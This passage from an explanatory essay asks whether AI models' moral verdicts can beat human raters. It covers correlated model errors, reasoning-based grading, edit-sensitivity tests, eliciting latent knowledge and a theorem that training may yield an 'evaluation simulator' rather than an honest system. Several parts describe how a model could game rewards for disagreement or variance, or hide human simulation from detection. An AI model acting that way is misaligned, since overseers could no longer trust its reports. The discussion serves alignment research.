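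Training could also teach a model what the winning sides had in common. On disputes about slavery, child labour and votes for women, the model would do well by siding with whoever wants legal protection for more people. That rule is little help with assisted dying, where both sides say they are protecting the patient.

### Agreement among separately trained models

If models from several developers all condemn the tracking parents and predict that most raters won't, their dissent is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. Their agreement also makes the dissent more likely to be correct if models share correct dissents more often than mistaken ones. Suppose a second model shares 80% of the first model's correct dissents and 20% of its mistaken ones. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that a dissent is correct by 4. If it also shares 80% of the mistaken dissents, its agreement doesn't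 change the odds.

On questions with right answers, models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

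*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as Hossain and colleagues found among the judges they studied. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that on 568 yes/no forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations overstate how many false beliefs the models share, because all the forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. For example, two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without believing anything false. Still, the suggested causes of the correlations apply equally to moral verdicts. The models learn from much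 of the same internet text, go through similar training on human feedback and have similar designs. Several models might condemn phone tracking because they all learned from the same essays about privacy.

If five models often share the same false gap on planted cases, a developer should give little weight to their agreement on contested ones. Rewarding agreement in training would remove most of any independence they had, since the models could agree by learning the others' usual answers.

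### Grading the reasons instead of the verdict

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue that evaluations should focus on the quality of a model's reasoning instead of the accuracy of its verdicts. For *MoReBench* (2025), a large attempt to do this, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. They weighted each criterion from −3 (badly damages an answer) to 3 (essential). A language model then classifies each answer by the criteria it meets.

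For MoReBench, experts also wrote strong reasoning for opposite conclusions on 30 of the cases. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ statistically significantly. This was the intended result, because a fair test of reasoning shouldn't favour either conclusion. But it also means a high score can show only that a model's dissent is defensible, since equally careful reasons for the raters' verdict might have earned the same score.

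Scores also depend heavily on how the test asks for the reasons. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write lists of criteria for 100 MoReBench cases. The lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the considerations in the experts' lists, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke MoReBench's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

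Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that models reason about morality better than people thought. But an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama captured 86% of the experts' considerations, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. If such a small model can list most of the considerations, listing them is weak evidence of good judgment. It is harder to decide how much each one matters, which is usually what people dispute in contested cases. A model trained on such criteria could learn to mention every consideration and then give whichever verdict earns the most reward.

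Human graders have weaknesses too. When Kilov and colleagues had 586 people compare pairs of answers to moral scenarios, the graders didn't rate professional philosophers above laypeople on any of five aspects of moral reasoning. The philosophers may have been no better on those cases, or the graders may have been unable to recognise that they were. Kilov and colleagues also warn that differences in writing style may have influenced the comparisons between people and models.

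#### Testing what changes the verdict

Editing a case and checking whether the verdict changes, as in the diary example with the sister's missed work, gives evidence that doesn't depend on how well the model writes. An edit that doesn't matter morally should leave the verdict unchanged. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that surface edits reversed 7% to 8% of verdicts, while changing the perspective reversed 21% to 27%.

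*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) warns that generic answers would pass a stability test perfectly, much as the collapsed models did in the truth-serum experiments. A developer should therefore compare how often a model's verdict changes on edits that ought to reverse it with how often it changes on edits that shouldn't. If those rates are 80% and 8%, the difference is 72 points. A model that always gave the same answer would change on 0% of both, and a model that answered at random would change on about 50% of both, so each would show a difference of zero.

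The comparison requires agreement about which edits matter, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) concedes that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual". *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reviews research in which people's own verdicts shift with how closely the people in a story are related and how directly someone causes a harm. Philosophers disagree about whether such things matter or are distractions, so a model that ignores them may be wiser than its raters or may be missing something.

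When a case contains a checkable detail, though, a developer can edit the case to show that a model judges it better than the raters do. Suppose the developer moves the pharmacist's reason for refusing, the dose, deeper into the story, so that 70% of raters miss it and condemn the refusal. The model doesn't condemn the refusal, and correctly predicts that 70% of raters will. When the developer points out the dose, nearly all of those raters change their minds. Persuasion can't easily explain this change, because anyone can check the dose.

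That would show better judgment, but only in noticing things. Models don't always do this well. When Kilov and colleagues hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, graders rated three of six models worse than laypeople at finding them. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even a model that never misses a detail might weigh privacy badly against a parent's fear, and the phone-tracking case has no hidden number that would settle it.

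### Getting a model to report what it knows

All these checks rely on a model's answers. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report the information it has instead of what a human would believe. In their standard example, an AI system guards a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows it in place. The system may have information about the theft, but if people trained it by checking its answers against the video, it may have learned to say what someone watching the video would believe. Researchers call a system that does this a human simulator, and a mirror model is a human simulator for moral questions.

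In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main proposals, situations where a human simulator would do as well as an honest system. These counterexamples are thought experiments, and many depend on human simulation being much simpler and faster than honest reporting.

A human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the thief has faked the video, while an honest system gives different answers. One proposal therefore rewards answers that vary more with the system's internal state. But a system could earn this reward by using its internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which situation to describe, out of those a human would consider possible given the video. Its answers would vary as much as the reward requires without reporting what the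 system knows about the diamond. A reward for moral disagreement has the same flaw, because a model can disagree with the raters without knowing anything they don't.

Another proposal is to detect a human simulator from its internal workings. A system that simulates people must contain something like a model of human thinking, so researchers could test whether its workings help to predict human behaviour and penalise it if they do. The test could miss a simulator whose workings are scrambled. Such a system still answers as a human would, but nobody can easily adapt it to other tasks, and training could select a version that does badly on the prediction tasks used to set the penalty. A developer who finds no trace of human prediction behind a model's moral verdicts therefore can't conclude that the verdicts are independent.

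The Alignment Research Center also rejected proposals that resemble two of the checks on moral verdicts. The first is to train several systems and keep those that agree, which helps only if some of them are already honest. If training favours human simulators, the simulators will tend to agree with each other. The second is to train a system on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. The system may only learn to simulate an evaluator slightly more careful than the last. Similarly, a model that did well on past moral disputes could have learned to predict the next generation's opinions.

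### The impossibility theorem of June 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the one that the system itself considers most likely to be true. An evaluation simulator gives the answer that its evaluator considers most likely. The theorem assumes the following:

- Every question asks for the value of a variable in a causal model of the world, and the developers and the system share the same set of variables.
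- Training rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make one in at least one other situation.
- Training is indifferent among all systems that answer optimally in the training situations, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every program in a training set as working or faulty. A system that learns which programs work earns the same reward as one that learns what the engineer would say. The two systems differ only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch, which they encounter only after training.

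The theorem shows only that this may happen, not how likely it is. The abstract presents the result more broadly, as a limit on any training by feedback that depends only on the system's behaviour, and omits the assumption of indifference. Real training doesn't meet that assumption, since it tends to favour some solutions, such as those close to the model it started from. The theorem doesn't address whether those tendencies favour honesty, which remains an open question.

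A companion theorem matters more for moral verdicts because it does not assume perfect feedback. It applies to almost all environments in which the best answer depends on circumstances and the answer affects only the reward. In these environments, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that answers optimally is an evaluation simulator. Anyone who hopes a model will have better moral judgment than its raters already believes that the raters make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are surely predictable.

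Neither theorem directly covers the gap reward, which a model receives for contradicting a forecast instead of for matching an evaluator. They also don't directly cover a method that Alizadeh and colleagues tested, which uses no human labels. It searches for a set of moral verdicts that don't contradict each other, each of which the model can easily predict from the rest. On a sample of everyday moral judgments, its verdicts matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for each of the four models tested. But "what most people would call wrong" is also a coherent idea, and the method may have found that instead of what is wrong. Because the researchers scored the verdicts against human judgments, a model that perfectly mirrored those judgments would have scored 100%.

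### Whether the theorem covers moral verdicts

Friedl and colleagues give no moral examples, so the answer has to come from their definitions. The theorem applies only to questions that have a true answer the evaluator can get wrong.

According to moral realism, acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, the question "Is it wrong to track her phone?" has a true answer, raters can be mistaken about it, and the theorem applies if the causal model includes wrongness as a variable. The assumption of shared variables is less secure. If a model has learned to use "wrong" to mean something slightly different, such as "harmful", it may honestly answer a different question from the one asked. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside.

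Relativists hold that right and wrong depend on the standards of some group. If "wrong" means whatever the raters condemn, the raters can't be mistaken and the theorem doesn't apply. A human simulator would then be both honest and correct, and no disagreement with the raters could show better judgment. The theorem applies again if "wrong" means what the raters would condemn after full reflection, because their first verdicts can then be mistaken.

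On some views, there are no moral facts at all. Error theorists think every claim that an act is wrong is false. If they are right, the true answer to the phone-tracking question is "not wrong", as it is for every other act, and raters are mistaken whenever they condemn anything. The assumption of perfect feedback would then fail in any ordinary training set, and a model that condemns what the raters accept would never be right. Expressivists think a moral verdict expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. On the simplest version of that view, moral questions have no true answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

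Even then, there may be a fact about the model's own attitude, such as whether the verdict it states is the one that guides its advice when nobody is testing it. Developers can't observe this directly. If they ask the model about it and reward the answers that evaluators believe, the theorem applies to those answers, and the model may learn to report the attitude evaluators expect. Sincerity is therefore a problem whether or not moral facts exist. If they don't, "better judgment" would need another meaning, such as judgment that is better informed, more consistent or closer to what people would endorse after reflection. Developers can use hidden details and edited cases to test whether a model is well informed and consistent without settling whether moral facts exist.
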